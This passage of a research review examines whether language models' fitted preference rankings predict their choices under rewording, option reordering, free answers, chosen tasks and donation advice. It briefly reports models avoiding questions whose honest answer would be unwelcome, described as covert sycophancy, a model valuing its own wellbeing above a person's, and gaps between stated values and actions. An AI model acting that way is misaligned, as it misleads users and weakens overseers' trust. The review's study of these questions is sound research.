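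Mazeika and colleagues do claim that another of their methods generalises to new scenarios. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of the simulated citizens' choices, which raised its agreement with the panels on test pairs from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. But there were 373 outcomes, so each appeared in about 55 training questions on average. Unless the researchers split the outcomes between training and testing, almost every test question combined two that the model had already seen. The trained model also showed less political bias, which is better evidence of generalisation but doesn't measure how accurately anyone could predict a particular new choice.

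### Leaving out whole outcomes

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested a probe on unseen options. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and had each model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a probe to predict them, using 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for adjustment and 1,000 for testing. They fitted the test utilities to a separate set of choices, so no comparison involving a test task influenced the probe.

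The correlation between the predicted and fitted utilities of the unseen tasks was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The researchers then sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as mathematics, coding and fiction, and predicted the utilities in each topic using a probe trained on the other 13. The correlations fell slightly, to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. The predictions still accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in Gemma's utilities and 76 percent in Qwen's.

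These correlations combine all 14 topics, so they partly reflect differences between topics. A probe that had only learned to give harmful requests a low utility would still show some correlation, even though it is easy to guess that a chatbot would prefer other tasks. To test how much the content of the tasks could explain the result, Gilg and colleagues trained similar probes on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents a text's content as a list of numbers. These probes predicted the utilities less well for both models, and the gap was wider when a whole topic was left out.

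The comparison isn't conclusive, because the encoder has only 8 billion parameters and the larger models may represent the content in more detail. Changing the internal activity directly gives stronger evidence. In Gemma, the researchers shifted the activity for one task in the direction that the probe associates with high utility, and the activity for the other task in the opposite direction. The probability of Gemma choosing a given task was about 1 percent when the shifts favoured the other task and about 99 percent when they favoured that task. Random directions had no effect. The probe had therefore found a direction that can control Gemma's choices, though the same method didn't work on Qwen.

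Gilg and colleagues also checked whether Gemma's utilities depend on which other tasks are in the survey. They removed each of the five sources of tasks in turn, along with every comparison involving its tasks, and refitted the utilities. The remaining tasks' new utilities correlated with their old ones at 0.93 to 0.99, so a task's place in the ranking depends little on the other tasks in the survey.

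This is good evidence that a rule fitted to some tasks can predict preferences about others, even on a new topic. However, it comes from only two models and covers only tasks. For other options, such as kayaks or election results, the evidence covers only new pairs. Within a single format, one ranking usually summarises a model's answers well and predicts its choices in new pairs. A ranking can also do this for some models' answers about which of two cities has more people, but it then reflects the model's population estimates rather than its preferences.

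## Changed wording, option order and ways of asking

The surveys described so far each used one format. Other experiments changed the wording, the order of the options or the permitted answers to see whether the models' preferences stayed the same.

### Rewording the survey

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their survey of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with five kinds of change:

| What changed | Versions |
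|---|---|
| Language | English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish |
| Syntax | Different capitals, punctuation and spacing, or added typing errors |
| Phrasing | For example, "Which option do you prefer?" or "Which of these choices would you select?" |
| Labels | A/B, C/D, X/Y, 1/2, One/Two, Red/Blue, Alpha/Beta |
| Surroundings | The question alone, or after a log of software work with a bug report, code and a fix |

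They fitted new utilities for each version and correlated every pair of sets. They report high correlations for both models and all five kinds of change. They also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes while revealing a software log in ten steps, and GPT-4o mini's utilities drifted with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If those slopes are per step, the largest drift is about 0.6 over the whole log. That is small on a scale from about −3 to 3, but it could reorder outcomes whose utilities start close together.

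The researchers used random utilities as a baseline, which is easy to beat. Even two sensible choosers with different preferences would agree that an asteroid strike is worse than a kayak. When a model answered as Bernie Sanders and then as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the two sets of utilities correlated at 0.98.

A correlation that high can hide many reversed choices. Suppose the same survey in two languages gives these utilities:

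| Outcome | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| You receive a kayak | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| You receive a horse | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| You receive a pet parrot | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| You receive $10 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| An asteroid devastates the Earth | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The correlation between the English and French utilities is 0.98, but all six choices among the kayak, horse, parrot and $10 are reversed in French. The English utilities would therefore predict only nine of the 15 French choices. The correlation is still high because it depends mostly on the outcomes with utilities far from the average, which are poverty and asteroids, and the two sets of utilities agree about those.

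Most surveys contain a smoother spread of outcomes. If two sets of utilities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of pairs they rank in opposite orders is arccos(r)/π. This is about 6 percent for a correlation of 0.98, 10 percent for 0.95 and 14 percent for 0.90, and most of the reversed pairs have similar utilities. Even at 0.98, rewording would reverse about the same share of choices as Zhou and Ackerman's utilities mispredicted within a single format. Fitting utilities in English and counting how many French choices they predict would be more informative.

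*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows that an average can stay stable while individual answers change. The researchers tested the model on questions about social bias that included "unknown" as an option, and moved the options through every position. Using one fixed arrangement instead changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8 percent of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining depending on where the options were.

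Wording can also change how a model trades off one good against another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. They gave the seven open models the same choices as a conversational question, a compact list and a more neutral sentence. Under all three wordings, all seven favoured the investment with the higher return whenever it also had the lower risk.

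The researchers then estimated how strongly each model penalises risk, expressed as a number β. For Gemma 4 31B, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. It fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 for Llama 3.1 8B, which reacted only weakly to the returns under any wording, and by more than half for Ministral 3 8B. A researcher could therefore predict the easy choices under a new wording, but could not predict the trade-offs for some models.

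### Choices that follow the position

When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern on its uncertain pairs, but with "B". The researchers concluded that a model forced to choose when it has no preference expresses its indifference by always picking the same letter. As evidence, they showed that averaging the two orders, which turns such pairs into ties, markedly improved held-out accuracy across many models.

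However, averaging would also help if the models had real preferences and a bias towards one position. Suppose the option listed first gets a bonus b. The probability of picking x over y when x comes first is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y) + b) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

and when x comes second, b is subtracted instead of added. In the earlier example, the essay's mean was 0.8 above the horse's and the square root was 1, so without a bonus the model would pick the essay 79 percent of the time. With a bonus of 3, it picks the essay almost always when it comes first and 1.4 percent of the time when it comes second. The average is 51 percent, and 20 answers would produce an exact tie about 87 percent of the time. The fitting would treat the model as indifferent even though it has a clear preference.

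Averaging improves accuracy here because it cancels the bonus. Without averaging, the answers depend on which outcome the researcher listed first, and no utility function can predict that. Averaging would also improve accuracy for a model that ignored the options on some questions and always answered "A". If the researchers averaged the answers to the test pairs as well, the test also became less noisy. The improvement is a good reason to average, but it doesn't show that the models were indifferent.

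The car example doesn't settle the question either, because a position bonus would also decide the choice only when the two options are close. A finer series of prices would tell us more. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it keeps answering "A" in both orders from $2,000 to $6,000, either the position is worth a lot of money to it or it has no settled preference between the two. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) uses prices in a similar way to study models that shop for headphones. At equal prices, the models nearly always chose the product listed first, and how much more they would pay for it depended on how sensitive they were to price.

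The best evidence for the indifference reading comes from choices between identical options. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models two identical investments, and nine of the models gave one letter more than 95 percent of the probability on average. So models tend to favor one letter when the options are the same. But position also decided some choices where the options differed. The table shows how often the seven open models picked the same position in both orders, with 1,260 comparisons of each type.

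| Type of choice | Decided by position |
|---|---|
| One investment has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| The fitted utilities are equal | 42% |

Both readings predict that position matters more as options get closer. But on the pairs with equal fitted utilities, the models still favoured one investment by an average of 1.8 in log-odds, or a probability of about 86 percent, after the researchers removed the effect of position. The average includes pairs that position didn't decide, but it suggests that many of these choices were not ties for the models.

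In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) tested whether a model's tendency to favor one letter depends on how researchers access the model. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, mostly about work and moral values, and collected 20 answers per dilemma in each option order. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so each option's average across the two orders was exactly 50 percent. They then retested the three models that seemed most neutral. The table shows the share of dilemmas in which each model's most common letter was the same in both orders.

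| Model | Original access | Direct API access | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | not available | 22% |

A model that chose by coin toss would score about 34 percent, so chance could explain Sonnet's 50 percent but not DeepSeek's result. With the original settings, averaging would make DeepSeek look nearly indifferent in all 18 dilemmas, but with reasoning enabled it usually followed the content of the options and often had a clear preference. Won and colleagues don't claim that these preferences are its true values, since reasoning may create a preference rather than uncover one. Either way, utilities fitted to the original answers would have been nearly useless for predicting the answers given with reasoning enabled.

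Reasoning doesn't always reduce the bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to explain their thinking before choosing, the bias towards the first option grew in three of them and turned into a bias towards the second in Qwen3 8B. The result may not apply to larger models with built-in reasoning.

The habit can also vary between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. Depending on the run, position decided 8 to 84 percent of the choices, with a median of 40 percent. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11 percent of the time in one and 49 percent in the other. This difference is hard to explain if the model has one fixed way of expressing indifference.

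According to the review in *GYROval* (2026), researchers also disagree about whether models favour a letter or a position. Swapping the outcomes under fixed labels can't separate the two biases, because "A" always comes first. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) replaced the letters with arbitrary two-character codes in a task where a Qwen model picked the best of several images. The model still picked the first image 52 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent expected by chance, so at least part of its bias came from position. Averaging results across the orders cancels either kind of bias.

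Order effects don't explain all the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gave the options random labels and analysed each wording and order separately. Every model still broke the paper's consistency rule on every list, although unequal noise across outcomes can also break that rule.

To test the two readings, a researcher could fit the utilities and the bonus b to the answers in each order, without averaging, and then enable reasoning to reduce the bias. If the model had weak preferences that the bonus outweighed, its new choices on the tied pairs should mostly follow the fitted utilities. If it was indifferent, its new choices should be unrelated to those utilities. A single bonus may be too simple, though, since Buchanan and Foster found that the bias varied with the investments on offer. On present evidence, some ties reflect indifference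 and others a preference masked by the bias, so an average near 50 percent isn't enough to tell which.

### Letting the model decline

Another way to look for indifference is to give the model a "No preference" option. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did this for one of the findings in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in all pairs of 11 countries, in both orders, using a four-point scale with no midpoint, which forced it to favour one country, and a five-point scale that added "No preference".

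GPT-4o's answers again favored lives in some countries over lives in others on the four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" every time on the five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that the original ranking reflects the format more than any stable preference.

That goes a little too far, because developers train chatbots to treat people equally, and GPT-4o might pick a neutral answer whenever it can but still lean towards some countries when it can't. The unequal ratings also came from a scale instead of the original choice between two letters, which is modest evidence of transfer. The comparison is loose, because the researchers averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities. But the forced choices clearly don't predict what GPT-4o does when it can decline. If it gave a neutral answer whenever two utilities differed by less than some threshold, that threshold would have to exceed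 the largest gap among the 11 countries. Varying the number of lives as well as the country would show whether such a threshold exists.

*Mind the Gap* studies neutral answers in 24 models. It ranks 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection, in two ways. For the stated ranking, the researchers ask a model which of two values should generally take priority. For what they call the revealed ranking, they present 3,000 detailed dilemmas, many of which cast the model as an AI system in a difficult position, such as monitoring a clinical trial. When the model picks an action, the values that action supports gain points, much as chess players gain rating points by winning. The dilemmas are still hypothetical, so the ranking is "revealed" only in the looser sense.

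The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 1 if the rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. In some versions, the researchers allowed two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends".

| Stated values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
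| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When asked about values in general, the models gave neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. The paper leaves these answers out of the rankings, so the stated ranking in the second version depends only on comparisons where the model picked one value over the other. Those comparisons predicted its choices in dilemmas much better than forced answers did. This suggests that forced answers mix firm priorities with weak ones, and that only the firm ones predict choices in detailed cases.

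More capable models also tended to have higher correlations in the second version. Across the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, the rank correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58, compared with −0.20 when both parts used forced choice and −0.04 when both allowed neutral answers. This evidence is weak because there are so few models, and using ordinary instead of rank correlation lowers 0.58 to 0.42, which is not statistically significant.

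In the third version, many models avoided choosing so often that few decisions remained, so the low correlations don't show that stated values are irrelevant to the dilemmas. The Mistral 3 8B models gave neutral answers in nearly every dilemma, while the Llama models mostly kept choosing. A ranking based on a handful of decisions is unreliable, and the researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99 percent of the time. Predicting the neutral answers instead of discarding them would make better use of the data.

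The neutral answers in *Mind the Gap* were also always options C and D. In the Korean study, the model answered "unknown" 92.6 percent of the time when that option came first and about 95.3 percent when it came later. A similar effect could slightly change the neutral rates in *Mind the Gap*, but it couldn't explain differences as large as those between the Llama and Mistral models.

The researchers also tried to bring each model's choices in the dilemmas closer to its stated ranking by putting the ranking in its instructions and telling it to follow the ranking strictly. A few small models, such as Gemma 3 4B, became somewhat more consistent, but many others, including the Claude models, became less so. The researchers compare this with earlier work by Liu and colleagues, in which such instructions improved agreement by about 23 percent for a set of three values but only 4 percent for a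 set of six. Models may apply a list of 16 priorities poorly, or they may link actions to different values than the researchers do.

### Comparing and rating

Khan and colleagues also tested how much question format changed the answers of five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the scale or asked for an answer in words instead of a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human populations of 15 countries.

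In a second experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters. The letters in each pair expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers varied four things:

- whether the model compared the two letters or rated each one separately
- whether it gave its reasons before the rating
- whether the scale had four, five or six points
- whether it answered as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

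Asking for reasons had the largest effect, reaching 0.77 for letters that emphasised the long or short term. On the same measure, switching between comparing letters and rating them separately had an effect of at most 0.17. Not every change is an inconsistency, since a hiring manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter. But rating two letters separately should put them in the same order as comparing them directly.

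People often fail this test too. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied choices between two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. An example would be a 90 percent chance of $4 against a 10 percent chance of $40. Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher selling price for the riskier one than for the safer one. No utility function fits both responses, because the safer bet would need the higher utility to explain the choice and the lower utility to explain the price.

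The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or confusion had caused these reversals. They repeated the experiment in 1979 with tighter controls and real money, but the reversals persisted. One explanation is that people setting a price start from the size of the prize, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning.

A person or a language model can show preference reversals and still have preferences. Economists can still use past choices between bets to predict new ones, but to predict the prices people put on bets, they also need to know how people arrive at a price. Likewise, predicting a model's ratings from its choices between lettered options requires knowing how the model produces a rating. A direct test would fit utilities to the choices, ask the model to rate each outcome separately, and count how many pairs the two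 methods put in the same order.

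## Free answers and tasks the model must then carry out

Survey answers attract attention mainly because people expect them to predict what a model will do. The best-known example is a claim about how many American lives GPT-4o would trade for one Japanese life.

### From a utility curve to an exchange rate

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities for each country. An exchange rate is a pair of quantities to which the two curves give the same utility. If N Japanese lives are worth M American lives, then

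a(J) ln N + b(J) = a(US) ln M + b(US),

and therefore M = exp( (a(J) ln N + b(J) − b(US)) / a(US) ).

Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries, and b is 1.15 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life has a utility of 1.15, because ln 1 is 0. Ten American lives have a utility of 0.5 × ln 10, which is also 1.15, so the exchange rate is ten to one. Since the slopes are equal, the rate is the same for any number of lives.

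If the American slope is 0.6 instead, one Japanese life equals 6.8 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives equal only 316 American lives, or 3.2 each. Starting from one American life gives a rate of ten to one. Mazeika and colleagues combine the calculations in both directions so that each rate is the reciprocal of the reverse rate. Readers who see only the single published number therefore can't tell whether the rate changes with the quantities.

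Small errors in utility can also cause large errors in the rate, because the formula contains an exponential. Raising one country's curve by 0.2 changes the rate by a factor of about 1.5 if the slope is 0.5, and by a factor of 2.7 if the slope is 0.2.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's life. They also found that the model valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, models deny ranking one group's lives above another's. Mazeika and colleagues take the exchange rates as evidence of hidden biases.

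### What ten to one predicts

The exchange rate predicts that in the survey GPT-4o will choose one Japanese life over five American lives, but 20 American lives over one Japanese life.

Olli Järviniemi, an AI safety researcher, objected that the claim suggests much more than this. A reader might expect GPT-4o to recommend sacrificing almost ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a military conflict. They might also expect it to count Japanese lives ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or to accept ten times the risk of death for American employees if it ran a company. Järviniemi thought the survey provided very little evidence for any of these predictions, and suggested testing them by simulating such situations and varying people's nationalities. (Slama and colleagues have since tested whether preferences predict advice about donations.)

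He was right that these are separate predictions. In the survey, a model says which of two pieces of news it would prefer, while someone allocating medicine has to decide who gets it. A critic reran the experiment with options that stated the trade-off explicitly. In one option, 600 Christians were saved and 500 Muslims died, and the other was the reverse. The preferences between religions and between countries became much weaker in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

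Mazeika replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so we should expect the utilities to change, and that the exchange rates moved much closer to one to one when models reasoned before answering. This is a reasonable defence of the utilities as a summary of quick survey answers, but it makes them less useful for predicting decisions. A model allocating medicine would usually know who goes without, and might well reason before deciding. GPT-4o also chose "No preference" every time in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, so the ten-to-one exchange rate seems a poor guide to what it would do.

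### Naming an option

Mazeika and colleagues tested one kind of behaviour beyond lettered choices. They asked models open-ended questions, such as the earlier one about saving a painting from a museum fire, and compared the answers with each model's utilities for the possible options. More capable models named their highest-utility option more often. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 36.6 percent of questions, and the largest models on more than 60 percent.

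How impressive these scores are depends on the number of options. A random guess among k options would be right 1/k of the time, so 60 percent would be close to chance with two options but far above it with 20. The paper's description of the test gives neither the number of options per question nor a score for guessing. The random chooser that Mazeika and colleagues simulated can't provide that baseline, because it only chose between two lettered options.

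Always predicting the most popular option is a better baseline than random guessing. This rule scores higher when the model's answers are more concentrated. The table shows two possibilities. In one, the second most popular option comes up half as often as the most popular, the third a third as often, and so on. In the other, these fractions are a quarter, a ninth, and so on.

| Number of options | Random guess | Most popular option, shares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 ... | Most popular option, shares of 1, 1/4, 1/9 ... |
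|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 65% |
| 20 | 5% | 28% | 63% |

In the last column, the rule scores above 60 percent however long the list is. We don't know whether models' answers are this concentrated, but questions about famous paintings seem likely to produce a few favourites. A model might name a painting simply because most writing about the museum mentions it first. If fame also raises a painting's utility in the survey, the utilities will predict the free answers without having guided them.

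However, 60 percent could be close to the highest possible score. The Bradley–Terry model extends to longer lists if the probability of choosing each option is proportional to e^λ, where λ is the option's strength. If five options have strengths 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the language model chooses each option over the next one down 73 percent of the time in a pair, and names the strongest of the five 64 percent of the time. Even perfectly fitted utilities would then predict only 64 percent of the answers. The reported score is therefore compatible both with excellent utilities and with utilities that add nothing to a guess based on fame.

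To tell these apart, a researcher could look only at questions where the best-known option doesn't have the highest utility. The researcher could also compare how well a different model's utilities predict the same answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have closely similar utilities. If Llama 3.1 405B's utilities predicted GPT-4o's free answers as well as GPT-4o's own did, the test would show that the models have similar preferences, but not that each follows its own utility function.

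After Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the simulated citizens' choices, its free answers named its highest-utility option 30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6 percent. They conclude that the link between utilities and free answers mostly survived. But some agreement would remain even if the training had changed only the lettered choices, as long as the old and new utilities often ranked the same option highest. It would be more informative to check whether the new utilities predict the new free answers better than the old utilities do. If they do, the training changed the free answers as well as the lettered choices.

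### Hypothetical bias

Even the free-text test asks about an imaginary fire, so the model's answer doesn't affect any real painting. Mazeika has argued that this matters little, because what a language model says is effectively what it does. That is true when a model writes code or approves a payment, because its text has consequences. But the question about the fire looks like part of a questionnaire, and a model could easily treat it that way.

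People often say they would pay more for something when the question is hypothetical than they do when they have to hand over the money, which economists call hypothetical bias. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average.

If people exaggerate what they would pay by the same factor for every good, the ranking of the goods stays the same. Someone who says they would pay $30 for a mug and $60 for a lamp, but really pays $10 and $20, still values the lamp more. Their answers predict which one they would choose, but not what they would pay. The ranking can change if they exaggerate more for some goods than others, such as by saying they would give $90 to a wildlife charity but really giving $5. Surveys of language models might have the same problem, because they include both outcomes that sound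 admirable, such as lower global poverty, and ordinary goods, such as kayaks and cash.

Wang and colleagues cite this difference in people as a reason to make models carry out the tasks they choose.

### Choosing work and then doing it

They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model took part in three experiments:

- In the tedium experiment, it chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 40 or 80 words. Three kinds of task were tedious, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors.
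- In the question experiment, it chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from the website Quora and wrote 20 more with the help of a language model.
- In the job experiment, it chose between tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

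At the same output length, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. A general dislike of long answers can't explain this difference, so the models' choices depended on the content of the work as well as its length. The difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation is not statistically significant with so few models.

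For the other two experiments, Wang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry models and converted the strengths to Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The gap between the most and least popular types of question was typically over 600 points, which corresponds to choosing the more popular type 97 percent of the time. The language models preferred explaining concepts and troubleshooting to recommending products or making ethical judgments.

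The models also had strong preferences about particular features of a question. The table shows the effect of each feature, with the others held constant, and the resulting probability that a model picks a question over one with the lowest level of that feature.

| Feature | Effect in Elo points | Probability of picking it |
|---|---|---|
| A response could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
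| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene language | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues describe avoiding unwelcome honesty as a covert form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models labelled the features themselves, and their labels often differed, so the exact sizes are uncertain. We also can't tell from the choice what happens when a user asks only the awkward question, since the model then has no easier one to pick.

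In the job experiment, professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest, while real estate, retail and finance ranked low. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for sectors of the economy, lower than the 0.79 for types of question. A researcher could therefore predict a model's favourite types of question fairly well from another model's choices, but the model's own choices would be more useful for predicting which job it will take.

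Models still chose by position when they had to do the work. The researchers estimated a position bonus alongside the preferences to keep it out of the Elo ratings. In the job experiment, the bonus averaged 417 points for models that didn't reason, enough to pick the same position about 92 percent of the time when two jobs are equally attractive. For models that reasoned, it averaged 101 points, or about 64 percent. Llama 3.3 70B had a bonus of 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of whichever job came first, so the order of the jobs would predict its choices better than the jobs themselves.

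More capable models formed fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for hypothetical outcomes. The correlation was −0.67 for questions. For jobs, it weakened to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position bias.

These experiments provide much better evidence about choices of work than a survey about kayaks. However, they don't measure hypothetical bias, because no model chose between the same tasks without having to do one. A researcher could easily add this condition, fit utilities to the hypothetical choices, and count how many of the real choices those utilities predict. If the two sets of choices matched, future studies could use hypothetical questions, which take less work, at least for tasks.

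### Does one setting predict another?

Wang and colleagues also observed what the models did when they were given no options to choose from. Each model wrote 20 essays on topics of its choice and had 20 sessions of "free time" with a command line and web access, each lasting up to ten turns.

The essays were very similar. Another language model labelled 84 percent of them "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. The sessions varied more between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical objects such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

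The 20 questions added to the question experiment link the essays to the models' choices. To write them, the researchers gave a language model some of the freely written texts and asked for a Quora question that might have prompted each one. An essay about fungi, for example, led to a casually worded question about why scientists find fungi so interesting. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine types of real question, often by hundreds of points.

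This is a case of transfer from what models write freely to the questions they choose to answer. But a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, so the models may have been responding to the writing rather than the topic. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* suggests this possibility in its title, and Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written questions. They tried to make the leisure questions look human by varying their grammar, capitalization and length. A further test would be to have the same language model also write questions about troubleshooting and product recommendations. If models still preferred the leisure questions, the topic would be the more likely reason.

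The experiment also treats leisure as one category for all 20 models, so it doesn't test whether GPT-5.4 prefers questions based on its own essays to questions based on Llama's. A model-specific utility function would need to predict such differences, which a taste for reflective topics shared by all the models would not produce.

Predicting the models' essays from their choices among real questions looks less promising. Their favourite questions asked them to explain a concept or fix a problem, but they seldom chose to write anything informative or instructive in their essays. Someone who had seen only their choices among questions would probably have expected explanations rather than meditations on silence. The preferences also differ somewhat between questions and jobs. Technical work was popular in the job experiment, but in the question experiment the models preferred explaining concepts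 to coding-related tasks.

These are qualitative comparisons. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurately preferences fitted in one setting predict choices in another, nor do they score held-out pairs within a setting. Their design would make it hard to do so for individual questions. They divided the 200 questions into 20 groups of ten, each containing one question of each type, and asked only about pairs within a group. No chain of comparisons connects questions in different groups, so the data can't determine their relative utilities without further assumptions.

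Each type of question appears in every group, though. A researcher could fit a utility for each type using 19 groups and predict the choices in the twentieth, which contains ten questions not used in the fitting. The published data include the models' saved answers, so this would require no new experiments. To test transfer between settings, the researcher could then classify the GDPval jobs by the same features as the questions, such as how technical or tedious they are, and predict the choices between jobs.

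### Stated values and risky behaviour

Some researchers compare a model's broad values with its choices in particular situations. In the trolley example from *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han also changed the number of people who would die on the other track from one to two. A model that accepts sacrificing one person to save five but refuses to sacrifice two hasn't contradicted itself, because the principle it endorsed doesn't cover the second case. A mismatch between a principle and a decision is therefore clear evidence of inconsistency only if the principle determines what the decision should be.

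Wang and colleagues describe two other studies that found such mismatches. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) found a substantial gap between the values that models state and the actions they choose based on those values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models agree with each other almost perfectly on their stated values, far more than people do, but often behave differently from what they report. If every model states the same values, nobody can use those statements to predict which model will behave worse.

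*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) avoids this problem by inferring values from choices instead of asking about them. Like *Mind the Gap*, it ranks 16 values by a model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas, which could involve deception, power-seeking or other risky behaviour by an AI. Models generally gave privacy a high priority and creativity a low one, and their priorities depended on whether the situation affected humans or other AI systems.

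The paper reports that several of these values, including harmless-sounding ones such as care, predict risky behaviour both in the dilemmas and in HarmBench, a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The result within the dilemmas is partly circular, because the same choice can both reveal a value and count as risky behaviour. HarmBench is a better test of transfer because its requests weren't used to rank the values.

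With 16 values tested, some apparent predictors may be due to chance. If none of the values were related to compliance and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56 percent chance that at least one passed the usual 5 percent threshold. Safety training could also produce a real correlation by changing a model's choices in dilemmas and making it refuse harmful requests, even if the choices and refusals don't affect each other. The ranking could still help a developer decide which of two models needs closer testing. To predict which harmful requests a particular model will accept, the developer would need evidence about how that model's refusals vary between requests.

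## Advice, refusals and quality of work

A model that ranks one charity above another might recommend the preferred charity more often, refuse fewer requests that involve it, or do better work when that charity would benefit. Slama and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested all three. Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of work, but with more controls.

### Donation advice

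Slama and colleagues tested five frontier models from two companies and identify them only as A to E. They chose 72 organisations that do varied kinds of work and asked each model about all 2,556 pairs, five times each. An organisation's score depended only on how many comparisons it won. Since every organisation was compared with every other one equally often, this gives the same ranking as a Bradley–Terry model. As a second measure, they had each model rank 36 of the organisations in a single answer. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

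In separate conversations, a simulated user said they had won $1,000 in the lottery and asked which of two organisations to give it to. Another user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 organisations. The table shows how strongly each model's behaviour followed its ranking. A positive number means that preferred organisations got more recommendations, more money, fewer refusals or more correct answers. (BoolQ is a reading test, described below.)

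| Model | Recommendation | Split of $100,000 | Refusals to recommend | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.15 | never refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 | never refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

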